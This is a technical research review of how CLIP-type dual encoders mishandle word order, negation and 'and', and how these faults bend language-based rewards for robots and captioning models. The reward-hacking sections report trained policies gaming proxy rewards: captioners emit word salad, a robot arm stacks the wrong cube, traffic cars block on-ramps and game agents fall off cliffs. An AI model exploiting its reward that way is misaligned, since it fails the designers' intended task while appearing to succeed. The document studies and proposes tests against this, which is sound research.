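| CLIP (B/32) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (B/16) | 10.8% | 34.7% | 2.1% | 84.1% |
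| SigLIP 2 (L/16) | 14.0% | 44.3% | 2.3% | 83.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | 15.2% | 39.7% | 4.2% | 84.3% |
| chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

SigLIP 2 is much better than CLIP at colours but hardly better at positions. The SugarCrepe averages are high mainly because only 912 of its examples swap words. The rest replace or add a word, which a bag-of-words model can detect. CLIP scores 80% on replacements but 62% on swaps, according to *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025). Models can also improve without training on swapped captions. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP without any and got the best score on swapped attributes of the methods it compared, though not on swapped objects.

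Models that process the picture and the sentence together do far better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 69.8% on Winoground and 91.1% on ColorSwap. Even the small joint encoders in *BEiTScore* (2026) score above chance on Winoground. The difficulty therefore comes largely from comparing two vectors computed by separate encoders.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the usual scoring is too strict. They ask only whether the two correct pairings have a higher total similarity than the two wrong ones. For image vectors s₁ and s₂ and sentence vectors g₁ and g₂, the difference between the totals is

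$$(s_1\cdot g_1 + s_2\cdot g_2) - (s_1\cdot g_2 + s_2\cdot g_1) = (s_1-s_2)\cdot(g_1-g_2)$$

By this measure the original SigLIP rises from 30% to 88% on ColorSwap and from 10% to 67% on Winoground, where chance is now 50%. The right-hand side shows what changed. The difference between the two sentence vectors usually points the right way, but when each sentence is used alone, what the vectors have in common outweighs it, much as the word "no" barely changed CLIP's rankings.

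A reward of s·(g₁ − g₂), with the swapped sentence as the baseline, would rank the two pictures in each pair correctly just as often. But the subtraction cancels most of what the sentences share, including "cube" and "plate", so the reward would hardly change if the cube fell off the table.

### The binding is stored, but in different places

Koishigarina and colleagues asked whether CLIP's vectors lack binding information or whether they contain it but cosine similarity doesn't reflect it. Using synthetic scenes with two objects, they trained linear probes to read a given object's colour or another attribute from either the image vector alone or the caption vector alone. They tested the probes on scenes with attribute-object pairings not seen in training. In the matching test, CLIP was scored on whether it matched the image to the right caption rather than the swapped one.

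| Dataset | Probe on images | Probe on captions | CLIP's matching | Matching after a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

Chance accuracy is 12% or 25% for the probes and 50% for matching. In a harder test, probes on image vectors detected whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. Their accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching stayed at chance.

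Comparing the probes with chance makes them look more impressive than they are. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on images and 85% on captions. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report that, with random encoders, probes on reconstructed scene vectors reached 82% for captions and 90% for PUG:SPARE images. A probe can therefore find traces of binding that training did little to create. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) also cautions that conclusions about binding in CLIP rest mainly on linear probes.

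The linear correction is better evidence, because it makes the stored information affect the score. Koishigarina and colleagues freeze both encoders and multiply the caption vector by a matrix A, which they train on correct and swapped captions. The score becomes s·(Ag). To see how this can work, suppose the first number in each vector records which words or things are present, while captions store the pairing in the second number and images store it in the third.

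| | Vector | Score with the red-cube picture | Score with the blue-cube picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-cube sentence | (1, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| red-cube sentence after correction | (1, 0, 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Here the pictures have the vectors (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5). Each encoder distinguishes the two arrangements, but the dot products are equal until the matrix moves the caption's second number into the third position. CLIP's vectors seem to have a similar problem. The cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the caption probes was only 0.09 to 0.20 before the correction, and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

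Gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. A matrix trained on COCO photographs raised CLIP's score from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribution test, from 63% to 82% on its relation test, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The corrected model was slightly worse at classifying single objects.

Lo's analysis of the training loss helps explain why CLIP never learned this alignment. Suppose each training picture comes with its caption and one wrong caption, and a fraction π of the wrong captions use exactly the same words as the right one. Ignoring word order then raises the loss by at most π log 2, plus a term that is tiny when the other wrong captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 uses the same words, binding can lower the loss by at most about 0.00007.

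Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object, which explains up to 92% of the variance for captions and 84% for PUG:SPARE images. But the way CLIP combines "red" and "cube" into a vector for "red cube" differs from one combination to the next, and a small neural network could not reproduce the rule. CLIP's text and image encoders can therefore agree on familiar combinations but disagree on new ones.

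### Is binding geometrically impossible?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim. They set out four conditions for a space of unit vectors that scores by cosine:

1. A picture scores higher with words for objects it shows than with words for absent ones, and changing an object's attribute moves its picture less than changing the object.
2. A picture of a red cube is closer to "red" than a picture of a blue cube is, and pictures with the same colours and objects in different pairings have different vectors.
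3. Vectors reflect where objects are and how they are arranged.
4. Vectors reflect negation.

They argue that a space that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. For binding, the argument has three steps. A picture of a cube and a plate should be close to both objects and far from everything else. Kang and colleagues write this as a maximisation problem, whose solution points along the sum of the cube vector and the plate vector. Next, colour should change an object's vector only a little, so they write a red cube as (1 − δ) times the cube vector plus p times the vector of the word "red", where δ is small. If "red" suits cubes and plates equally well, p is the same for both, and the same goes for the weight q of "blue". Adding the objects then gives

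$$i_{\text{red cube}} + i_{\text{blue plate}} = (1-\delta)(i_{\text{cube}} + i_{\text{plate}}) + p\,t_{\text{red}} + q\,t_{\text{blue}} = i_{\text{blue cube}} + i_{\text{red plate}}$$

The two scenes have the same vector, which violates the second condition.

The algebra is right, but it assumes more than the conditions require. The first condition requires only that some scores be higher than others, not that a scene's vector exactly solve the maximisation problem or that colour act purely by addition. Suppose we add one more number to every picture and caption vector, ε for the red cube on the blue plate and −ε for the swapped arrangement. Each picture then scores 2ε² higher with its own caption than with the other, apart from a tiny rescaling to length 1. If ε is small enough, every strict inequality that held before still holds. Kang and colleagues checked that adding random noise makes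 little difference, but a trained encoder could add a systematic component.

Lo reaches the same conclusion from a different formulation of the conditions, which some arrangements of vectors satisfy. Any proof that binding must fail therefore needs a further assumption about the encoder or its training. There is also direct evidence from Uselis and colleagues, who trained small dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, the models bound colours and shapes that had never appeared together in it. They did so by multiplying concepts, as in the example with 1 and −1. So the argument in *Is CLIP ideal?* applies to encoders that build scenes purely by addition, as CLIP nearly does, but it does not rule out better encoders.

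Kang and colleagues propose an alternative that works without settling this question. They keep CLIP's vector for every token and every image patch and compute all the cosines between them, giving a 30-by-197 grid. They replace the rows for words such as "above" with fixed random patterns, and a small neural network turns the grid into a score. After training on COCO pictures, the method raised accuracy from 63% to 96% on a test of object colours (chance is 50%) and from 31% to 64% on What's Up (chance is 25% as scored here). On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, whose captions are longer, a version built for freer language reached only 64%, against 60% for CLIP. The method also no longer has a sentence vector to use as an axis.

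### Sentence encoders without images

The method of Hwang and colleagues takes its reason vectors from T5, which has no image encoder whose vectors could conflict with its own. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that measured how far T5's averaged vector, or that of a common sentence transformer, moves when two words are swapped. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that T5 might be why the image generator Imagen handles combinations better than generators that use CLIP's text encoder. But Imagen also uses T5's separate token vectors, so its success is weak evidence about the averaged vector.

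Whether averaging preserves binding depends on how the token vectors record it. Suppose the encoder marks each word with its place, so that "red" and "cube" carry the tag "first" and "blue" and "plate" carry "second". If the tags are simply added to the words, the total is

$$\text{red} + \text{cube} + \text{blue} + \text{plate} + 2\,\text{first} + 2\,\text{second}$$

Swapping the colours of two objects leaves the sum of the token vectors unchanged, so the average loses the pairing of colour and object even though the tokens contained it. But if the token vector for "cube" itself includes a feature for a red cube, the average keeps the pairing.

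Both patterns occur in language models that generate text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text linked colours to objects by position, whereas models also trained on images carried the colour at the object's own token. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gave language models two facts, such as what Ruby eats and what Simon eats, then asked about one person. Switching the question to the other person moved the internal vector in nearly the same direction across different names (average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93), but the direction reversed when the two facts swapped order.

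If a sentence encoder relied on order in this way, its vectors for "the blue plate is under the red cube" and "the red cube is on the blue plate" might be far apart, although the sentences describe the same state. These results are only suggestive for T5, because its encoder uses both earlier and later words when it processes each token. The probes on CLIP's captions make it likely that T5's vectors contain some information about which word goes with which, but not that they contain much.

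### Stored and usable information in a reward

With frozen encoders, the distance between two sentence vectors limits how differently they can score any picture. If all vectors have length 1 and the sentences have cosine c, then

$$|s\cdot g_1 - s\cdot g_2| \le \lVert g_1-g_2\rVert = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

At c = 0.98 the limit is 0.2, and a picture reaches it only if its vector points exactly along the difference. Lo measured these distances in 14 models, and the models made the most errors on the kinds of SugarCrepe example with the smallest distances (a correlation of 0.99). The distance only sets an upper limit, though. Even if a probe can read the pairing perfectly from the sentence vector, the reward cannot reflect it unless the image encoder stores the pairing along the same direction. A policy trained on such a reward could get nearly as much reward for putting the blue cube on the red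 plate as for the intended arrangement, and more if the wrong arrangement were easier to see. The linear correction can help, but training it requires captioned pictures.

A trajectory encoder can learn the missing alignment if its training data include comparisons for both sentences. It can learn to place the two kinds of trajectory on opposite sides of the difference between the sentence vectors, however small that difference is, but a small difference again requires long embeddings. At a cosine of 0.98, the shortest embedding that scores 1 with one sentence and −1 with the other has length 10. If the data include only "the red cube is on the blue plate", the encoder can learn from the preference labels which arrangement to reward, so the sentence vector doesn't need to record the pairing.

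As with negated task descriptions, the problem arises when a designer enters the swapped sentence as a new task, because the reward will probably still favour the red cube on the blue plate. Training on both sentences would fix this for red and blue, but it would help with a green cube and a yellow plate only if the text encoder marks pairings the same way for every colour. CLIP does not, and nobody seems to have tested whether T5 does.

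## How far can a reward go wrong when its direction is off?

Each fault described so far can turn a reward's direction away from the one the designer intended. We can use a simple model to see how much a given error in direction matters. Let the vector x list the features of a situation, such as the size and redness of the cube a robot lifts. The intended reward is w·x and the reward in use is v·x. The vector v represents the whole scoring process, so an error in either encoder changes it. For example, if the image encoder is a linear map M and the sentence vector is g, then v = Mᵀg.

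Let S be the covariance matrix of the features over some collection of situations. The correlation between the two rewards is

$$\rho = \frac{v^{\top} S w}{\sqrt{(v^{\top} S v)(w^{\top} S w)}}$$

Suppose the designer wants size, w = (1, 0), but the reward tracks redness, v = (0, 1). If each feature is 1 or −1 and both values are equally common, S has ones on its diagonal and the correlation c between size and redness elsewhere, so the formula gives ρ = c. The correlation between the two rewards is therefore 1 when every large cube is red and every small one blue, −1 when the colours are swapped, and 0 when all four kinds of cube are equally common. The vectors v and w are at right angles in all three cases, so the designer can't infer the angle from a high correlation on held-out training data. Similarly, the models that Hwang and colleagues trained without reasons ranked nearly all held-out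 pairs correctly, but only until the colours changed.

### What an angle costs

Let v and w have length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If training moves a policy's average features a distance d along v, the intended reward changes by d cos θ. Moving the same distance along w would increase it by d.

| Angle | Share of the available gain | Sideways movement, as a share of d |
|---|---|---|
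| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 87% | 50% |
| 60° | 50% | 87% |
| 90° | 0% | 100% |
| 120° | −50% | 87% |

By this measure, moderate errors in direction lose only part of the gain. The average direction over four contexts that share little had a cosine of 0.69 with each of them, so it would still earn 69% of the gain. But when the direction is off by 60°, most of the movement goes into features the designer did not ask for. That is harmless only if w covers everything the designer cares about, including the glass next to the cube.

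The angle is the right measure for a policy that can change every feature independently. Many training methods instead penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour it started with, usually by its KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The correlation matters more in that case. If the features under the starting policy are normally distributed, the best policy for v·x at a divergence of K shifts the average features along Sv, and the intended reward rises by

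$$\rho\,\sigma_w\sqrt{2K}$$

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the intended reward under the starting policy. Training on w itself would gain σ_w√(2K), so the share obtained is exactly ρ. A robot that can only choose between a large red cube and a small blue one does perfectly well with a reward for redness. A robot that can also paint the cubes may just paint them red.

A shared component affects the two measures differently. Suppose v is the earlier sentence vector (2, 1, 0) and only its second entry carries the concept. Its cosine with (0, 1, 0) is 0.45, so a policy that could move freely would get less than half the gain. But if the camera and background never change, the first feature has no variance and ρ is 1. This may partly explain why a plain CLIP cosine was good enough to teach the humanoid several poses.

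Training a trajectory encoder adjusts M. The score along a reason vector ψ is (Mᵀψ)·x, and for any nonzero ψ, some M makes Mᵀψ equal to w. A poorly placed sentence vector therefore need not point the reward in the wrong direction, but ambiguous data can. When the larger cube is always red, every v with v₁ + v₂ > 0 ranks the training pairs correctly. Such a v can be up to 135° from w, so the outcome could range from the full gain to a loss of 71%. If a second task with the colours reversed uses the same score, v₁ must exceed |v₂|, as before, so the angle stays below 45° and the policy gets at least 71% of the gain.

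### Where the linear model breaks down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is linear in these frequencies, even if the reward is a complicated function of the state. The frequencies that real policies can achieve fill only a bounded region with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly along v until it reaches a face, then along that face in whatever direction still raises v·x. This new direction can be more than 90° from w even if v is not.

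Suppose the intended reward direction is w = (1, 0) and the direction in use is v = (0.5, 0.87), 60° away. A policy that moves one unit along v raises the reward in use by 1 and the intended reward by 0.5. If it then reaches a limit and can only move in the direction (−0.2, 0.98), each further unit raises the reward in use by 0.75 but lowers the intended reward by 0.2. After three further units, the reward in use is about 3.2 higher than at the start, and the intended reward is 0.1 lower.

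Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small simulated environments, using pairs of random rewards that they blended to different degrees. It occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, less often when the angle was small and more often under stronger optimisation. Because the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens with rewards that people design. They also derived a stopping rule for designers who know an upper bound on the angle. The rule prevented every fall in these experiments, but it stopped optimisation so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

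A correlation also holds only for the behaviour on which someone measured it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this fact. A reward R̃ counts as a reasonable proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r under some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Writing ΔJ for a policy's improvement over the base policy, they prove that

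$$\frac{\Delta J_R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\tilde R}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² term grows when the new policy often visits states and actions that were rare under the base policy. If the proxy reward has risen by two standard deviations and r = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true improvement as long as χ² stays below 21. At r = 0.5 the limit is 5.3.

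Without such a restraint, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The policy learned to have its cars block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck. The true reward dropped from about −2,300 to −57,400. With a penalty on χ², it improved to about −1,150. None of these rewards came from sentences, so the sizes of the losses don't carry over, but the mechanism should. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also found reward hacking where the proxy and the true reward were still clearly correlated under the trained policy, so a correlation that survives training doesn't rule it out.

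Finally, the encoders themselves are not linear, and optimisation tends to find inputs unlike any in the encoder's training data.

### Captions trained on CLIP scores

Image captioning offers the clearest record of what happens when training strongly optimizes CLIP's cosine. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), Cho, Yoon and colleagues trained a captioning model to imitate human captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise that cosine. The CLIP score in the table is 2.5 times the cosine between picture and caption, with negative values set to zero. CIDEr measures how many word sequences a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same picture. The last column shows how often the same CLIP model, given only the caption, ranked the right picture first.

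| Reward in the second stage | CLIP score | CIDEr | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP score | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP score and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training on the CLIP score raised the average cosine only from 0.30 to 0.34, yet CIDEr fell by 90%. One caption for a picture of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The captions did mention more of the background details that human annotators had listed, which is what the researchers wanted from CLIP. In terms of the linear model, v had a positive component along descriptive detail and almost none along grammar. The last column shows that the trained captions led to the right picture more often than human captions, which did so only 29.5% of the time, but CLIP was effectively judging captions that had been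 trained on its own score.

To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words in human ones. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small network that estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical, and kept the image encoder frozen. The new reward was

$$R = 2\times\text{CLIP score} + g$$

It removed most of the repetition and brought CIDEr back to 71.0. Human judges preferred the resulting captions in 51% of comparisons and those of the CIDEr-trained model in 31%.

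*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a different captioning model and counted repeated words. Before reinforcement learning, captions averaged about 1.5 repetitions and scored 112.4 on CIDEr.

| Reward | Repeated words per caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| PAC score, from a CLIP model fine-tuned on cleaner captions | 5.1 | 40.7 |
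| Self-Cap | 2.6 | 81.4 |

Moratelli and colleagues' own remedy, Self-Cap, fine-tunes CLIP to reject the faulty captions that the first two rewards produced. Captions they corrupted by hand worked much less well as negative examples, with a CIDEr of 41.2. Optimisation apparently found weaknesses that the hand-made corruptions did not cover. However, on the same kind of image features, Self-Cap scored only slightly higher on CIDEr than the earlier grammar reward (72.0 against 71.0) and repeated words slightly more often.

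In *L-CLIPScore* (2025), Li, Peng and colleagues trained a captioning model on the score of a compressed CLIP. Training failed with that score alone but succeeded when they mixed in a metric based on shared word sequences. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard reinforcement learning began to exploit CLIP-based scores as soon as fine-tuning started, so stopping early did little to help.

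One would expect repeated and jumbled words from an encoder with bag-of-words behaviour. But captioning keeps the picture fixed and varies the sentence, which is the reverse of a robot's reward. These failures show that the text encoder has gaps that can be exploited, but they do not show that a policy can exploit them when the designer's sentence never changes.

### Robots and game agents trained on similarity scores

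*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for robots. A simulated arm had to place a red cube on a wooden block while a blue cube lay nearby. The reward was the cosine between the embeddings of the instruction and the last camera frame from LIV, a frozen dual encoder made for robot control. The arm's basic policy stayed fixed, and training only selected among 24 random noise sequences that steer its movements. The table combines four training runs, each with 64 test attempts.

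| | Before training | Trained on LIV's cosine | Trained on true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | −0.170 | −0.163 | −0.177 |
| Red cube on the block | 32% | 6% | 88% |
| Blue cube on the block | 28% | 69% | 7% |

When policies were trained on LIV's reward, the cosine rose and success fell in all four runs. Training on true success had the opposite effect. Over the range these policies could reach, LIV's reward therefore pointed the wrong way, like a direction more than 90° from the intended one. The differences in cosine are tiny, but they are consistent, which is enough to steer training.

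A failure of binding may have contributed to the error, because both cubes are in the scene whichever one the arm stacks. But an encoder that only ignored the pairing would score the two outcomes equally, and LIV scored the wrong one higher. Something else must also have affected the scores, perhaps how visible each cube is in the final frame. The experiment doesn't separate the sentence vector's error from the image vector's.

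Luo and colleagues also tested Robometer, a newer reward model that processes the video and the instruction together instead of comparing two vectors. An arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer, also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged (+1.6).

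Their explanation uses the same KL penalty as the formula above. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each trajectory by e^{r/β}, up to a constant. When the penalty is strong, the share of attempts with an outcome c changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

A reward can correlate well with success and improve success in training, yet still make a specific mistake more common. Training makes an outcome more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little, so both outcomes could become more common. Robometer separated successes from failures in general with an AUC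 of 0.85 but from wrong-drawer failures with only 0.54, so the overall figure hid the problem. On a real arm, the trained policies raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% of trials to 24%.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* documents agents exploiting rewards in games. The rewards came from CLIP-type encoders that were fine-tuned on expert play, then frozen while the agents learned. Cosine similarity stayed high for some altered pairs, including those with negated instructions, subtasks in the wrong order and half-finished tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, agents received reward for falling off cliffs and tended to settle for the easiest movements that earned reward.

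In Minigrid, a navigation game, an agent without extra rewards scored 24.9, and agents with one of two cosine rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4. A bonus for exploring new situations raised the score to 55.5, but adding the cosine rewards to that bonus lowered it to 17.3 and 30.9. The cosine rewards also hurt performance in Crafter, a survival game, and made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Minigrid's abstract shapes look very different from the pictures these encoders were first trained on, so the large losses there may be due more to the images than to the sentences.

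Recent reward models that don't rely on a single sentence vector can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a nut-assembly policy collected increasing reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *Dream2Reward* (2026) compared two learned rewards on a simulated manipulation task. Among the 20% of training checkpoints that each reward scored highest, the true success rate was 100% for one reward and 0.5% for the other. Replacing the cosine therefore doesn't by itself prevent exploitation.

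### From encoder fault to reward error

The table below shows how the faults from earlier sections affect a reward. Researchers observed the effects marked "policies" in trained policies, and those marked "scores" only in how a model scores or ranks inputs. The effects marked "inferred" follow from the geometry, but nobody seems to have measured them in a reward.

| Fault | Effect with frozen encoders | Effect with a trained trajectory encoder |
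|---|---|---|
| Component shared by all sentences | States that suit any text score higher (inferred) | Training on one reason shifts the scores for others (inferred) |
| Another concept mixed in | The policy also pursues the other concept (inferred) | The reward follows whatever accompanied the preferred behaviour (scores) |
| Different directions in different contexts | The reward weakens or reverses in a new scene (inferred) | The reward transfers poorly to a new task (scores) |
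| Negation blindness | What the sentence forbids earns reward (scores) | A new task and its negation get nearly the same reward (inferred) |
| "And" treated as an average | Half-finished tasks earn reward (policies) | The same for new tasks with two requirements (inferred) |
| Bag-of-words behaviour | The wrong object or order earns reward (policies) | A new task with swapped words gets nearly the old reward (inferred) |

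Negation blindness is probably the most dangerous of these faults for a frozen encoder, because it can push the angle past 90° on its own. CLIP ranked photographs in the wrong order for "no X" in almost nine out of ten pairs, so stronger optimisation should make the result steadily worse. Bag-of-words behaviour puts v nearly at a right angle to the part of the intention that depends on the pairing. The policy then gets little guidance on that part, and incidental differences between the images decide the outcome.

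The entries marked "policies" are stronger evidence that the behaviour occurs than of what causes it. Poor image embeddings may explain why some agents settled for easy movements as much as the way the encoder handles "and" does, and the same doubt applies to the blue cube case.

The two effects in the right-hand column that were observed in scores have at least as much to do with the training data as with the sentence vector. The models that followed colour were given no reasons during training, and the best accuracy on an unseen Meta-World task, 66%, could reflect too few training tasks rather than misaligned directions. The other four effects involve sentences that the preference labels did not separate, either because a new task reuses old words or because two reasons have similar vectors. Hwang and colleagues gave all the cube comparisons the same reason and never tested a negated or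 swapped task description, so their experiments could not have revealed these effects.

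## How can a designer test the direction, or avoid relying on one?

A designer can test whether a reason's meaning affects a reward by changing only the reason. This takes minutes with frozen encoders, but a trained trajectory encoder must be trained again for each new reason, on the same comparisons and preference labels.

### Replacing the reason

The table lists four replacements for "the cube is larger". Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the larger cube scores higher.

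| Replacement | Expected result with frozen encoders if the original vector encodes size | What unchanged accuracy would show with a trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| random vectors | accuracy scatters around 50% | the reason works as a tag |
| "the cube is smaller" | the ranking reverses | the preference labels alone set the polarity |
| "the gripper is clean" | accuracy is near 50% | the reason doesn't have to mention size |
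| "the cube has more volume" | accuracy hardly changes | the reward tolerates rewording, which a tag would do too |

An irrelevant sentence is a useful check on frozen encoders. If "the gripper is clean" also scores higher for larger cubes, the score probably reflects something like visibility, which would raise it for any sentence about the scene.

Random vectors need some care in ReCouPLe, the method of Hwang and colleagues, because the dot product of the reason ψ and the task description θ scales the training signal. An arbitrary random vector would change that dot product, so a drop in accuracy could have a trivial cause. To prevent this, the designer can keep ψ_T, the part of ψ that lies in the space spanned by the task vectors, and randomise only the remainder:

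$$\psi' = \psi_T + \lVert \psi-\psi_T\rVert\,u$$

Here u is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to every task vector. If the only task vector is (1, 0, 0) and the reason is (0.8, 0.6, 0), one such control is (0.8, 0, 0.6).

In the cube experiments, where every comparison had the same reason, this control should do as well as the real reason, apart from variation between training runs. It preserves the lengths and angles of the text vectors, which are the only properties of those vectors that can affect training.

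The control is more informative with several reasons, as in the transfer experiment with Meta-World's robot arm. Using a separate random vector for each reason would remove any similarity between reasons that does not come from the task descriptions. If accuracy on the new task then fell from 66% towards the 55% reached without reasons, those similarities probably helped. Each random vector would also need to be as similar to the new task's description as the reason it replaces, because a change in that similarity could also lower accuracy.

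After training with ReCouPLe, a designer can change the task description from "pick up larger cube" to "pick up smaller cube" and check whether the ranking reverses. This needs no retraining and tests the reward that the robot would use. Replacing the reason with its opposite is less informative because the method does not depend on the sign of ψ.

A harder test would show whether a reason can resolve an ambiguity. The designer would first train the encoder on comparisons in which size and colour vary independently, some with the reason "the cube is larger" and others with "the cube is redder". The designer would then train two rewards on comparisons from a new task in which the preferred cube is always both larger and redder, giving "larger" as the reason in one run and "redder" in the other. If the two rewards ranked a large blue cube and a small red one differently, only the sentence could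 explain the difference.

### Changing one feature at a time

The colour-swapped pairs of Hwang and colleagues change size and colour together. A designer should also compare cubes that differ only in size or only in colour. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same recording with one cube resized or repainted, and check that the resized cube still moves the same way.

Accuracy alone is not enough on these pairs either. The toy vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) both rank the larger of two same-coloured cubes higher every time. The ratio of the colour effect to the size effect distinguishes them, at 0.75 for the first and 1.33 for the second.

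Small test sets can hide such differences. When accuracy is around 80%, a designer needs about 500 pairs per condition for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error, as well as several training runs.

### Tests that researchers have run

Hwang and colleagues tried paraphrases, left out some of the reasons and removed parts of the loss, but they don't report testing random, opposite or irrelevant reasons. Researchers have run some of these checks on newer reward models, which process the video and the instruction together.

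*TOPReward* scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, rescaled the table of scores so that every row and column had the same total, and measured the share of the total score that fell on the correct instructions. That share would be 5% by chance. It was 42% for TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15% for Robometer.

Instructions from other tasks are easy to reject, however, because they usually mention different objects and actions. Luo and colleagues tried a closer alternative with Robometer, which had rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer. They rescored 3,584 attempts and changed only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, which showed that Robometer was using the instruction but not whether it could distinguish between the drawers. When the instruction named the wrong drawer, scores rose for attempts that had opened the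 right one and barely changed for attempts that had opened the wrong one. Subtracting the wrong-drawer score from the original score therefore made the reward worse at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUC of 0.19.

These models are also sensitive to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) kept each robot recording fixed and paraphrased its goal. Some paraphrases changed the apparent outcome from failure to success, or the reverse.

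### Why probes and ordinary accuracy are not enough

A linear probe can recover information that doesn't affect the score. A probe could recover almost perfectly from CLIP's caption embeddings which colour belonged to which object, yet CLIP matched images to captions at close to chance. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a similar gap in robot policies. When researchers changed the target in the instruction, probes could still recover the new target from the policies' internal vectors, but the policies often pursued the original one. A probe may not detect the concept itself, since probes trained without any examples of an object could still detect it fairly well from what accompanied it.

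A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on pairs that resemble the training data. In the two-task cube experiment, the model without reasons was 4 points behind ReCouPLe's best variant on ordinary picking pairs (95% against 99%), but 22 points behind after the colours were swapped.

Held-out accuracy can still be useful if the test set includes the relevant kinds of mistakes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on different rewards in three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy and the policy's performance. Their rewards ranged from an untrained model to a fully trained one, so the accuracies differed a lot. The correlation is weaker evidence about two rewards that both score 99% and differ only in the shortcut they use.

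### Scoring concepts separately

Instead of testing whether one vector can represent "not" and "and", a designer can take the logic out of the encoder. Alshehri and colleagues propose a method for this called logic-constrained score editing. A language model splits the sentence into concepts and notes which ones must be absent. The frozen dual encoder then scores each concept by its cosine sᵢ with the image, and a logistic function turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

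$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s_i-\mu)}}$$

For CLIP, μ is 0.22 and β is 30. If a concept must be absent, the method replaces p with 1 − p. For "and", it takes the harmonic mean of the values, which is close to the lowest. For "or", it takes a different mean that is close to the highest.

In the earlier example of a robot that should hold a cup and avoid a wall, averaging ranked a state with cosines of 0.32 and 0.16 above one with 0.23 for both. The logistic function converts the first state's cosines to 0.95 and 0.14, and both of the second state's to 0.57. The harmonic means are 0.25 and 0.57, so the second state now ranks higher.

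The full method does not discard the cosine of the whole sentence, which may contain information about the scene. It adds a correction to it:

$$s_{\text{edited}} = s_{\text{sentence}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{logic}}) - \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{mean}})\big)$$

Here p_logic is the result of applying the logic, p_mean is the plain average of the original pᵢ, and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Without any logical words, p_logic equals p_mean and the correction is zero. If the whole-sentence cosines in the example equaled the averages, 0.24 and 0.23, the edited scores would be 0.20 and 0.23.

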